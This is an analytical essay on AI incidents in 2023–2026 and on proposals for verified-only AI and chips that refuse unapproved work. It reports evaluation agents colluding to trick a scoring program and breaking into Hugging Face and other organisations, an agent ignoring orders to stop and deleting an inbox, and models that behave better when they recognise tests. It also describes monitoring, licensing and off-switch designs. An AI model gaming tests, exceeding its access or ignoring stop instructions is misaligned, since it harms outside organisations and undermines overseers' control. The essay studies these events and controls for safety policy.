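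The trial also used models from mid-2025. Anthropic was confident that its own models from that year were well short of being able to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology, but in September 2026 it wrote that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models. Its five biology cases involved working scientists, whom it doesn't accuse of intending harm. They already had the practical skills that the novices lacked, so the trial's result doesn't apply to people like them.

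### Accidents at AI companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models, running as agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access, broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had helped one another cheat through a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

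OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account of the causes. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the attack. Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. Earlier training had rewarded some forms of cheating, which may have encouraged more of it.

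OpenAI had left off the safeguards it applies to its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It later found that ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI also hadn't run its monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests. It calculates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. One team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related system failure in early July didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance.

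The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. The attack didn't improve the agents' scores, because many already had the answers they needed and were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain.

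Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests, had misunderstood each other, and the test machines had internet access although the models had been told they didn't.

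Three models were involved. Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and continued after it had identified the company as real in its reasoning. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security firm. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

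Anthropic argues that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, and that the safeguards on its released products would have blocked them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, Anthropic relied on an AI search of the transcripts, which missed a fourth incident, from January.

Other companies had similar accidents. A misconfigured test let a Gemini model into the systems of three companies in May, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*. Meta told reporters in August that one of its models had breached another company after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that their systems may have been affected. The issues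 in those notices ranged from bypassed access controls to unwanted edits on public wikis.

In June, an OpenAI research agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had reached both public and non-public files, according to Big Technology's *Here's Everything OpenAI's Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking*. The article calls the case the first known breach of a government website by an agent acting without orders. The Australian Senate asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify.

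The companies hadn't set out to break the rules or ignored a ban, so they weren't rogue actors, even though news reports often call such agents "rogue". Deterrence might work quite well on them, since they have reputations and assets to lose, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run after the attack. But a penalty for careless testing would be more useful than one for breaking into computers, which can't deter a company that doesn't know its software is doing it.

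### Agents on personal computers

Ordinary users began running agents with wide permissions in early 2026. The best known was OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a person's files, messages and accounts. In February Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent control of her personal computer. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that the agent nearly wiped her inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop, but NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that it deleted the whole inbox. If an AI safety specialist could lose control of an agent this way, less experienced users probably can too.

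The following month, an in-house agent at Meta posted incorrect technical advice on an internal forum without the approval of the engineer using it. Another employee followed the advice and made a change that exposed company and user data to unauthorised staff for about two hours. Meta said that nobody had mishandled the data and that the agent had only answered a question.

The harm in both cases was small and temporary, but personal agents can also give criminals a way into other people's computers. Anthropic lists OpenClaw installations among the targets of opportunistic hackers. A well-tested model inside a badly secured agent would still pass a check on its weights, and the owner might not know that anything was wrong.

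### What a control would have stopped

The table shows how the three kinds of control apply to these cases. It records whether a developer had released the model, rather than whether officials had approved it, because official approval was not generally required.

| Case | Who ran the system | Status | Where it ran | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos-GPT, 2023 | An anonymous user | Released model with new goals and tools | OpenAI's service, with the agent program probably on the user's computer | A check on the program, if it covered goals and tools |
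| GTG-1002, 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Released | Anthropic's service | A check on the customer, if the group couldn't disguise itself |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2025–26 | Criminals | Released | Hosted services, partly through a stolen key | A check on the customer, but not where they used the stolen key |
| Missile software, 2026 | A weapons cell in Yemen | Released | Anthropic's service | A check on the customer, if the cell couldn't disguise itself |
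| Radar-jamming software, 2026 | A military-linked researcher in China | Released model, plus a private one of unknown status | Anthropic's service and an internal network | A check on the customer for Claude; a check on the program for the private model, if unapproved |
| Open models without safeguards, 2026 | Mostly unknown | Altered | Many owners' computers | A check on the program in those computers; takedowns would stop only later downloads |
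| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Mostly an unreleased model under test | OpenAI's research infrastructure | A check on the program, if tests had no exemption |
| Three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic, with Irregular | Under test without release safeguards | Machines reserved for testing | A check on the program, if tests had no exemption |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | Research agent | Presumably OpenAI's own or rented machines | A check on the program, if research had no exemption |
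| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | A Meta employee | Free agent software; model unknown | A personal computer | A check on the program or an app-store review, if it covered permissions |

Several of the most serious cases came from tests that known laboratories ran on their own or rented machines. A control aimed only at outsiders would not have stopped them. A cloud provider that checked its customers would have approved OpenAI and Anthropic, and a repository could not have taken down models that nobody had posted there. Only a check on the program itself could have stopped those tests, and it would have had to cover unfinished models, which developers must run before anyone can approve them.

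Judging by the companies' own accounts, better isolation, monitoring during tests and a correctly configured network would probably have prevented most of the damage without any new hardware. A supporter of controls could reasonably reply that the companies knew about these precautions and still failed to apply them, so somebody else should enforce them. That would mean outside control over how laboratories run their tests, which is a different proposal from a list of approved models.

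However, the laboratories shouldn't get too much of the blame on this evidence, because they keep detailed records and have published some of their failures, while spies and criminals do neither. The deliberate attacks were also worse by amount of data stolen, since the Russian group and the ShinyHunters affiliates took far more than the agents at OpenAI or Anthropic did. Most of the documented attackers used released models on hosted services, and default refusal would have let those models run.

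According to the table, chips that by default refuse to run unverified models would have their clearest role against altered or private models on people's own machines. These are also the cases with the least public evidence about who uses the models and what harm results.

### Three years without a catastrophe

None of these incidents came close to the devastation that Bostrom and Tegmark worry about. That is somewhat reassuring about the systems of the past few years, but a few years without a catastrophe don't rule out a high annual risk. If the chance of a catastrophe were 20 per cent a year, three years would still pass without one about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Even at the 63 per cent annual risk in the thousand-operator example, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would be about one in twenty. The models have also changed so much that what happened in 2023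 is weak evidence about the risk in 2027.

Even a very large test can miss events that would happen every day in a widely used service. Anthropic first found harmful access in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Suppose it had also looked for a rarer and far worse event in the same runs and found none. If the runs were independent, that result would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about three in 141,006, or one in 47,000. At just under that rate, a service handling ten million similar tasks a day could still produce about 200 such events. Ordinary use is probably safer than these tests, which asked models to break into systems without the usual safeguards, but deliberate misuse might be more dangerous.

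Counting smaller incidents isn't a reliable way to estimate the risk of a catastrophe either. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. A rise in reported incidents can reflect more accidents, more agents in use or more people looking for accidents. Nobody knows how many minor incidents to expect for each catastrophe, since there has been no AI catastrophe to compare them with.

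Experts disagree about how to interpret the near misses. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning and might be the last. Big Technology reports that Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, has suggested the solution is probably "as simple as engineering". His view fits the misconfigured tests fairly well but the Hugging Face attack less well, because the agents in that attack got around OpenAI's isolation by finding previously unknown flaws.

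Outside investigators can't yet settle the matter because OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood limited their inquiry to the agents' behaviour. It excluded the safeguards, the extent of the damage and OpenAI's planned remedies. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. With that access, investigators could find out how often similar behaviour had occurred during training and whether the models would repeat it.

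## What "verified" could mean

Default refusal requires that somebody can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. How plausible that is depends on what "verified" means. It could mean, roughly from weakest to strongest, that a file is the one somebody approved, that a system passed tests, that it runs with required safeguards, or that a mathematical proof shows it obeys a rule. The stronger kinds of verification are available for far fewer systems.

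### Four kinds of check

A file check compares a model's hash or signature with an approved one. The machine that loads the model can do this within minutes, without human judgement. A match shows only that the file hasn't changed since its approval, so the check's value depends on what the approving body did before signing.

That body would usually have looked at test results. The developer, a government institute or a hired auditor runs the system on a set of tasks and counts how often it does something forbidden. The results apply to those tasks and to the tools and settings the system had at the time. Tegmark and Omohundro consider passing such tests necessary but not sufficient, and write that "absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence of its absence". This claim is too strong if real use resembles the tests, because thousands of runs without a failure limit the likely failure rate.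 It is about right when an attacker is searching for inputs that make the system fail.

A safeguards check, done while the system runs, might confirm that a content filter is on, that logging works, or that an agent has no internet access. A cloud provider can check this on its own machines, and a chip might one day report it through attestation. Such a check would have flagged OpenAI's July tests, in which the company had left off the safeguards it uses in its public products. The check doesn't show that the safeguards are effective, since a filter can be on and still miss a harmful request.

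A proof shows that a program obeys a stated rule for every input the rule covers, including inputs that no tester thought of. Anyone with a proof checker can confirm it. But the rule may not capture what people wanted, and the mathematical description may not match the real machine and its surroundings. Even a proof, the strongest check, is useless if the machine then loads a different program, so it must be paired with a check that the loaded file is the right one.

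### How code carries its proof

Proof-carrying code dates from a 1998 thesis by the computer scientist George Necula. Whoever will run the program publishes a rule, the supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the rule, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before running anything. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, a set of test problems for AI-written verified software, give a small example of a rule, about a bank's ledger. With a simple program added, the process goes like this:

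1. **Specification.** For every account name and every ledger, if the name is not in the ledger, then creating an account with that name gives it a balance of 0.
2. **Program.** The ledger is a list of names and balances. To create an account, the program adds a line at the top with the new name and a balance of 0. To look up a balance, it reads down from the top and returns the number beside the first matching name.
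3. **Proof.** Take any ledger and any name not in it. After the program creates the account, the top line holds that name and 0. A look-up reads the top line first, finds the name and returns 0. The argument works for any ledger and any new name, so it covers them all.
4. **Check.** A separate program, the checker, goes through a formal version of the proof line by line. It confirms that each line follows from the program's definition or from earlier lines by a permitted rule of logic. If any line doesn't, the machine refuses to run the program.

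The proof covers infinitely many ledgers, more than any tester could try. But the program still has a serious fault, because creating an account that already exists adds a new line at the top that hides the customer's real balance. The proof remains valid because the specification covers only names that aren't yet in the ledger. For most of their problems, Ye and colleagues reduce this danger by requiring each function to satisfy several specifications that interact.

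Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker for Metamath, a large collection of formal mathematics, can be written in 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof, whereas the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. With two choices for each symbol, there are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 symbols (2^40). Splitting the problem into two independent halves of 20 symbols leaves about 2.1 million strings to search (2 × 2^20). Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will learn to split proofs this way, as good programmers already do informally.

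An untrustworthy AI could write both the program and the proof, because the checker catches mistakes. Tegmark and Omohundro would not let the AI write the checker, and they would have people write the specification, with AI helping to make sure it is complete.

It is less clear how a neural network could carry a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro propose rewriting the network as ordinary code, assuming that a trained network is only one of many ways to carry out a computation. The AI might do the rewriting itself, or a second AI might do it by studying the first one's weights. They concede that an AI might need to reach AGI before it could write down everything it knows, which some researchers would consider too late. Nobody has yet turned a leading language model into verified code. Tegmark and Omohundro also mention keeping the inscrutable system but requiring it to prove that each action it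 recommends is safe.

### What AI can prove so far

Tegmark's success rates for AI-written verified code come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored. The AI models received only a specification and had to write both the program and the proof. The 82 per cent he reported was for Dafny and the 27 per cent was for Lean. The rate for Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language, was 44 per cent. Dafny and Verus fill in much of a proof automatically, while Lean usually requires more of the steps to be written out.

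These rates count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, usually within five attempts. The best single model solved 67.5 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 30.9 per cent in Verus and 17.9 per cent in Lean. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code. The team inspected a sample of successful answers and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language.

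Success rates are lower on harder problems. On classical algorithms, *AlgoVeri* (2026) reports 42.86 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex in Dafny and 11.69 per cent in both Verus and Lean. Ye and colleagues gave AI agents 43 software projects, adapted from real ones, with 90 minutes for each. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but proved every specification in only 27 projects. A chip that required a complete proof would reject the other 16, because any unproved specification could hide a violation. The median project ended with 65 lines of program and 1,077 lines of proof. Newer models and more time would probably raise the scores, but a modern AI system is vastly larger than any of these projects.

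A high success rate can also mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier method on short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Of those, 94.7 per cent included no guarantee about their result, and only 1.9 per cent had a guarantee that referred to the separate specification. The earlier method's examples hadn't included such guarantees, so the model was following instructions. Dafny's checks were correct, but it had little to check.

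Vempaty and colleagues illustrate a subtler failure with a program that should find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that always answers 0 will pass, even for the list 5, 3, 7. In their own system, every promise refers to the specification, but 11.5 per cent of the verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8 per cent on another failed hidden tests.

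Chips could be designed to require proof that software satisfies a rule fixed in the chip, as Tegmark and Omohundro intend, so that proving something trivial wouldn't be enough. That wouldn't help if the rule were badly defined. A bad definition of "largest number" is easy to correct, but nobody has a formal definition of "doesn't help anyone make a biological weapon".

### Gödel's completeness theorem

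Tegmark and Omohundro have a mathematical reason for accepting nothing less than proof. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem concerns statements that follow from a set of assumptions. If a statement is true in every possible case in which the assumptions hold, then it has a proof from those assumptions. Equivalently, if it has no proof, there is at least one possible case in which the assumptions hold and the statement is false. (Logicians call these cases "models", which have nothing to do with AI models.)

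Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to safety. Even the largest computers have a finite number of states, so they argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and a malicious one would use it.

The argument works for a small machine that somebody has described completely. An example is two traffic lights at a crossroads, with a list of every state they can be in and every change they can make. A checker can follow every possible change from the initial state and list the states it reaches. This must produce either a path to a state where both lights are green, which is a violation, or a complete list of reachable states without one, which is a proof of safety.

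With a larger machine, a proof may exist but be impossible to find. One gigabyte of memory holds 8 billion bits and so has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states. A failed search for a proof therefore doesn't show that the machine is unsafe. A violation can also be possible without being a practical danger. For a computer protected by a 256-bit key, nobody can prove that an intruder who doesn't know the key will never get in, because the intruder could guess it, though each guess has only about a 1 in 10^77 chance of being right. The owner needs a proof that break-ins are extremely unlikely, but Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs about probabilities among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

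A deeper difficulty is that descriptions of real systems leave things out. Suppose the assumptions about a drone cover its software but not its battery. "The drone never falls" then can't be proved, because the assumptions allow for a flat battery. The theorem guarantees a possible case in which the drone falls, but the actual drone may have an excellent battery, and that case may never arise. A false assumption is more dangerous than a missing one. If the assumptions wrongly state that the battery never fails, someone can prove that the drone never falls, and it can still fall. The theorem relates proofs to assumptions, but it doesn't show whether the assumptions are true.

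*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible and warns that a safety proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Omohundro answers such doubts by arguing that known physics already accounts for everything people encounter on Earth, and that the gaps concern places such as black holes. He may be right about the basic laws, but nobody can use them directly to calculate how a drone or a person will behave. Engineers therefore use approximations, and Tegmark and Omohundro call limiting the resulting errors a key challenge.

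The completeness theorem therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. A missing proof is a good reason for caution, especially if a capable adversary is looking for flaws, but it doesn't establish that a real system has a flaw.

### Mars landers, cars and viruses

Critics of provably safe AI point out that formal verification, which engineers already use, covers little of the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used it to rule out design errors in an onboard landing computer for all permitted inputs. Their proof did not show that the landing would succeed, or that the computer would keep working if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate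 from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

Makers of self-driving cars would profit greatly from a proof that their cars won't crash. They use formal methods on some components, but no car comes with such a proof, because sensors are imprecise and nobody can list in advance who might step into the road.

Safety is harder still to prove for viruses. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers to operate only with a proof of safety, but proving that a new virus is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, made up of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are more complicated. A simulation also needs data about its starting point. When Google scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data filled 1.4 petabytes,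 so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

Even a flawless proof would cover only the design. Someone would still have to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches that design and has no hidden defects. This is harder for a chatbot on a remote server that the user can't inspect.

Omohundro replies that engineers have always relied on approximate models and still built bridges that last for centuries. A formal proof could show that a design follows the engineers' rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the engineer. That would be useful, but rules for bridges are written for designers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice won't withstand powerful adversaries. He wants stricter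 models, and systems designed from the start to be easy to verify.

His reply about DNA is more modest and more persuasive. A synthesiser would make only sequences that a governing body had signed as safe. Biologists would decide what was safe, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. An AI chip could work the same way. Its designers would try to prove that it runs only signed programs, and testers would decide which programs to sign. That looks much more achievable than proving that an AI system will never cause harm. However, it amounts to a file check on very reliable hardware, so it gives up the guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro consider essential.

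The same distinction applies to computer security. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody may enter a given computer without valid credentials. People have proved the correctness of a small operating system called seL4, though it took enormous effort, and Tegmark reports that his collaborators are verifying the messaging app Signal. It is much harder to prove that an AI agent will never break into anyone else's computer, because that depends on flaws in other people's software, many of them undiscovered.

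In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called "guaranteed safe AI" that separates these tasks. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what people don't know about those surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can state an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than claim that harm is impossible. Progress with Dafny and Lean has been in writing programs and proofs, but the world model and the specification are bigger obstacles to verifying safety against the dangers that most worry supporters of default refusal.

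### When an approved system changes

A file check has the opposite weakness from a vague specification, because even a trivial change to the file alters the result. SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks and mixes each one into a running 256-bit result in 64 rounds. This mixing soon spreads the effect of a single altered bit across the whole result. If someone alters the first weight in a 100-gigabyte file of weights, which has about 1.6 billion blocks, about half of the final 256 bits will usually change.

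This sensitivity is deliberate, because if similar files had similar hashes, a forger would find it easier to build a harmful file that matched an approved one. But it also means that the hash shows only that a file has changed, not by how much or whether the change matters. A testing body could hash parts of the file separately to locate the change, but it still wouldn't know how the model's behaviour had changed. Limiting the size of permitted changes wouldn't solve this either, because small changes to the weights can have large effects.

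Strict re-approval would mean testing every new version. If each of the 3 million models on Hugging Face took one evaluator one day, 10,000 evaluators would need 300 working days, and by then people would have uploaded many more. A less demanding scheme could exempt small models or let trusted developers approve their own minor changes. Either would reduce the backlog by accepting files that no independent evaluator had tested.

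The four kinds of check give different results for some common cases:

| Case | File check | Tests | Safeguards check | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An approved model after fine-tuning (further training on new examples) | Fails | Out of date | May still pass | Void if it depended on the old weights |
| An approved model with new tools | Passes if it covers only the weights | Apply to a different system | Fails if it limits tools | Valid only if it covered the new tools |
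| An unfinished model in a laboratory | Fails | Incomplete | Can pass | Could cover the isolation around the model |
| A model that behaves better when it recognises a test | Passes | Misleading | Can pass, and the safeguards still apply in ordinary use | Still valid |

New tools are the hardest case for a control based on weights, because adding them doesn't change the model's file. An approval that covered them would have to include the system's permissions, which ordinary users may change every day.

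Approving every version of an unfinished model is impractical, because each step of training produces a new file. An approving body could instead inspect the laboratory's isolation, logging and monitoring. Such inspections would have been relevant to the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody would need to know in advance whether the model is safe.

Running more tests doesn't solve the problem of test recognition. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of ordinary tasks and of tests it doesn't recognise, but never in the 95 per cent of tests it does recognise. It would misbehave about 5 times in 10,000 tests and about 100 times in 10,000 ordinary tasks. The testers would underestimate the risk twentyfold, and more tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong answer. Dalrymple and colleagues want stronger guarantees partly because a system might detect tests.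 Monitoring during ordinary use would also help, though it finds problems only after people have started using the system.

### Who could certify a system

Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test leading models and have some of the necessary expertise. But the institute's results don't determine whether anyone may run a model. Apart from the approval regimes in China and the EU, a law in Illinois is the clearest step towards compulsory outside checks.

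Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026. Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits don't begin until 1 January 2028. Large developers also have until then to write the required safety framework, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

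The law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For a company just above the revenue threshold, those maximums are about 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue.

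*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that an auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own published framework, and does not have to assess what a model can do or whether its safeguards are adequate. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass. The audit is closest to a safeguards check, but it happens once a year, and a company may release several models in that time.

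A separate duty covers changes to a model between audits. According to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, developers must submit a transparency report before they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Because someone will have to decide what counts as substantial, this duty is more practical than re-approval by hash but easier to dispute. The state receives information about the model, but nobody has the job of approving it.

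Neither California nor New York had a comparable audit requirement when Illinois passed its law, according to Latham & Watkins. A California bill from 2025, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. Such a register could help people find out who is auditing AI companies and report misconduct, but it wouldn't settle what auditors should test or how safe a system must be.

The Illinois audits will also cover only a handful of very large companies. A hobbyist with a fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model is far below the revenue threshold, so the law doesn't require anyone to audit him. Under default refusal, someone would have to audit him and millions of others, or their systems would stay blocked.

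## Chips that refuse unapproved work

A list of approved AI systems blocks unapproved ones only if a machine enforces it. The chip is an attractive place for this check because every AI system needs a processor. But the chip's owner has physical access to it and may want to remove the check. Designers therefore base the check on a few keys and circuits that are hard to change after the chip leaves the factory.

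### From factory keys to expiring licences

Some of the hardware this requires is already on sale. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has cryptographic keys fused into it at the factory, as Ansari describes. Fusing permanently alters the chip, so the owner can't swap the keys later. A private key that exists in only one chip identifies that chip, because no other chip can produce the same signatures.

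Factory keys also make secure boot possible. When the chip powers on, a small permanent program checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, and the chip won't start firmware that fails the check. Some chips add rollback protection, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains as a version number in secure memory. If the number is 7, the chip rejects version 6 even though the manufacturer once signed it, which prevents older firmware from bringing back a flaw the manufacturer has fixed.

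Attestation lets someone check remotely what firmware and settings the chip has started with. The checker sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed statement containing that number and hashes of its firmware and settings. The checker uses the number to confirm that the statement is new, then compares the hashes with approved ones. Attestation does not block anything by itself, but the checker can act on the result, for example by refusing to send the chip a confidential file.

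An operating licence does block work. It has to expire because a stop signal would be unreliable: the owner controls the chip's connection to the outside world and could keep the signal out. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out a version in which each licence tops up a usage allowance. With small numbers, it works like this:

1. **Start.** The chip powers on with an allowance of 0 and does no useful work.
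2. **Request.** The chip generates a random number, and the owner passes it to whoever issues licences.
3. **Licence.** The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that random number and is worth 1,000 operations.
4. **Check.** The chip verifies the signature with a public key in its circuits and raises the allowance to 1,000.
5. **Countdown.** Each operation subtracts one. After 400 operations the allowance is 600, and at 0 the chip stops until a new licence arrives.

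A power cut resets the allowance to 0, so every chip in a data centre would need a new licence before work could resume. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days, which would give owners time to restore a broken connection or carry new licences in by hand.

The allowance runs down in the same way whether the chip is running an approved system, an unapproved one or a weather forecast, because these steps don't involve the model.

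### Offline licensing and the fixed set

In January 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published two proposals, which Ansari summarises. In one, offline licensing, a GPU drops to 1 per cent of its computing performance when its licence expires. RAND compared this with Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of processors they already have. Manufacturers therefore have some experience of switching parts of a chip on and off after a sale, though with customers who have less reason to resist.

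A fallback to 1 per cent hurts training far more than use. A 30-day training run would take 3,000 days, or more than eight years. If a chatbot's speed fell in proportion, one that normally produces 50 words a second would produce one word every two seconds. That is too slow to run a business on, but a patient person could still get an answer to a dangerous question.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a simple version of offline licensing that needs no new hardware. It estimates that existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support licences within a year through a firmware update. Because secure boot accepts only signed firmware, the component's manufacturer would have to cooperate, and each owner would have to install the update. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*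 (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats licensing as something governments might adopt later, if the risks justified it or for customers they trust less.

RAND's other proposal, the fixed set, would let chips in a pre-authorised group exchange data at full speed but keep their links to any chip outside the group slow. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips that exchange data constantly, so slow links would make it hard to build a training cluster out of small groups. The US agency that administers export controls asked for comments on a similar idea, which would limit links outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

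That limit would barely affect the use of a finished model. At 1 gigabyte per second, a 100-gigabyte file of weights takes 100 seconds to copy to another group, which can then run it. The limit may not hold back training for long either. According to research that Ansari cites, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models.

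Neither proposal involves checking which model the chips are running, so both control only who has computing power.

### Ten thousand off-switches

If the licence check is in one place on a chip, an attacker has only one thing to defeat. Petrie's embedded off-switches would put thousands of copies of the check on the chip. Each copy, which he calls a security block, would generate its own random number, need its own licence and keep its own allowance. It would also do a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stop doing it when its allowance ran out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits that do the work.

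The blocks would take up little room. The main part of each one is a circuit for checking signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at roughly 4 per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would add about 0.5 per cent. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is tight once designers add protection against physical attacks, but blocks five times the size would still add only about 2.5 per cent.

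Reusing an old licence would almost certainly fail if the random numbers were truly random. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and each block received two licences a day for five years, they would use about 36.5 trillion random numbers. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any of the old ones is about 1 in 10^25.

Under this scheme, a data centre with 100,000 chips would contain a billion blocks and need two billion licences a day. Computers can sign that many, but the data centre could not run without the licensing service. If somebody destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop permanently. Anyone who stole the keys could license any chip. Petrie's remedies include backups in several places and keys that work only when several parties cooperate. He leaves open who those parties should be, a question covered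 in the later section on who would hold the power to refuse.

Petrie's main aim is to stop an opponent, such as a secret billion-dollar project, from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. That is a sensible aim for a control on training, but it is less suitable for stopping someone with a copied model, who needs only a few working chips. The design might also prevent unauthorised use of a few chips, but it could meet its stated aim without doing so.

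### The guarantee processor

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most ambitious of these designs. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so it could apply rules about the work itself as well as count operations.

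If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would wipe the secret keys inside, so the device could no longer sign valid statements. The device could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. This system would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor would block the AI chip unless its firmware was updated regularly, perhaps every three months. Mandatory updates would let the rules change as AI changes, but they would also give whoever signs them continuing control over every device.

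As researchers have developed the idea, they have come to expect less privacy for chip owners. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposed certified firmware on the chip that would check whether work complied with internationally agreed rules, with the aim of avoiding central chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that the original vision was probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Nobody could justify complete confidence in an untested device, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit, and they would need a register of the devices' owners and locations.

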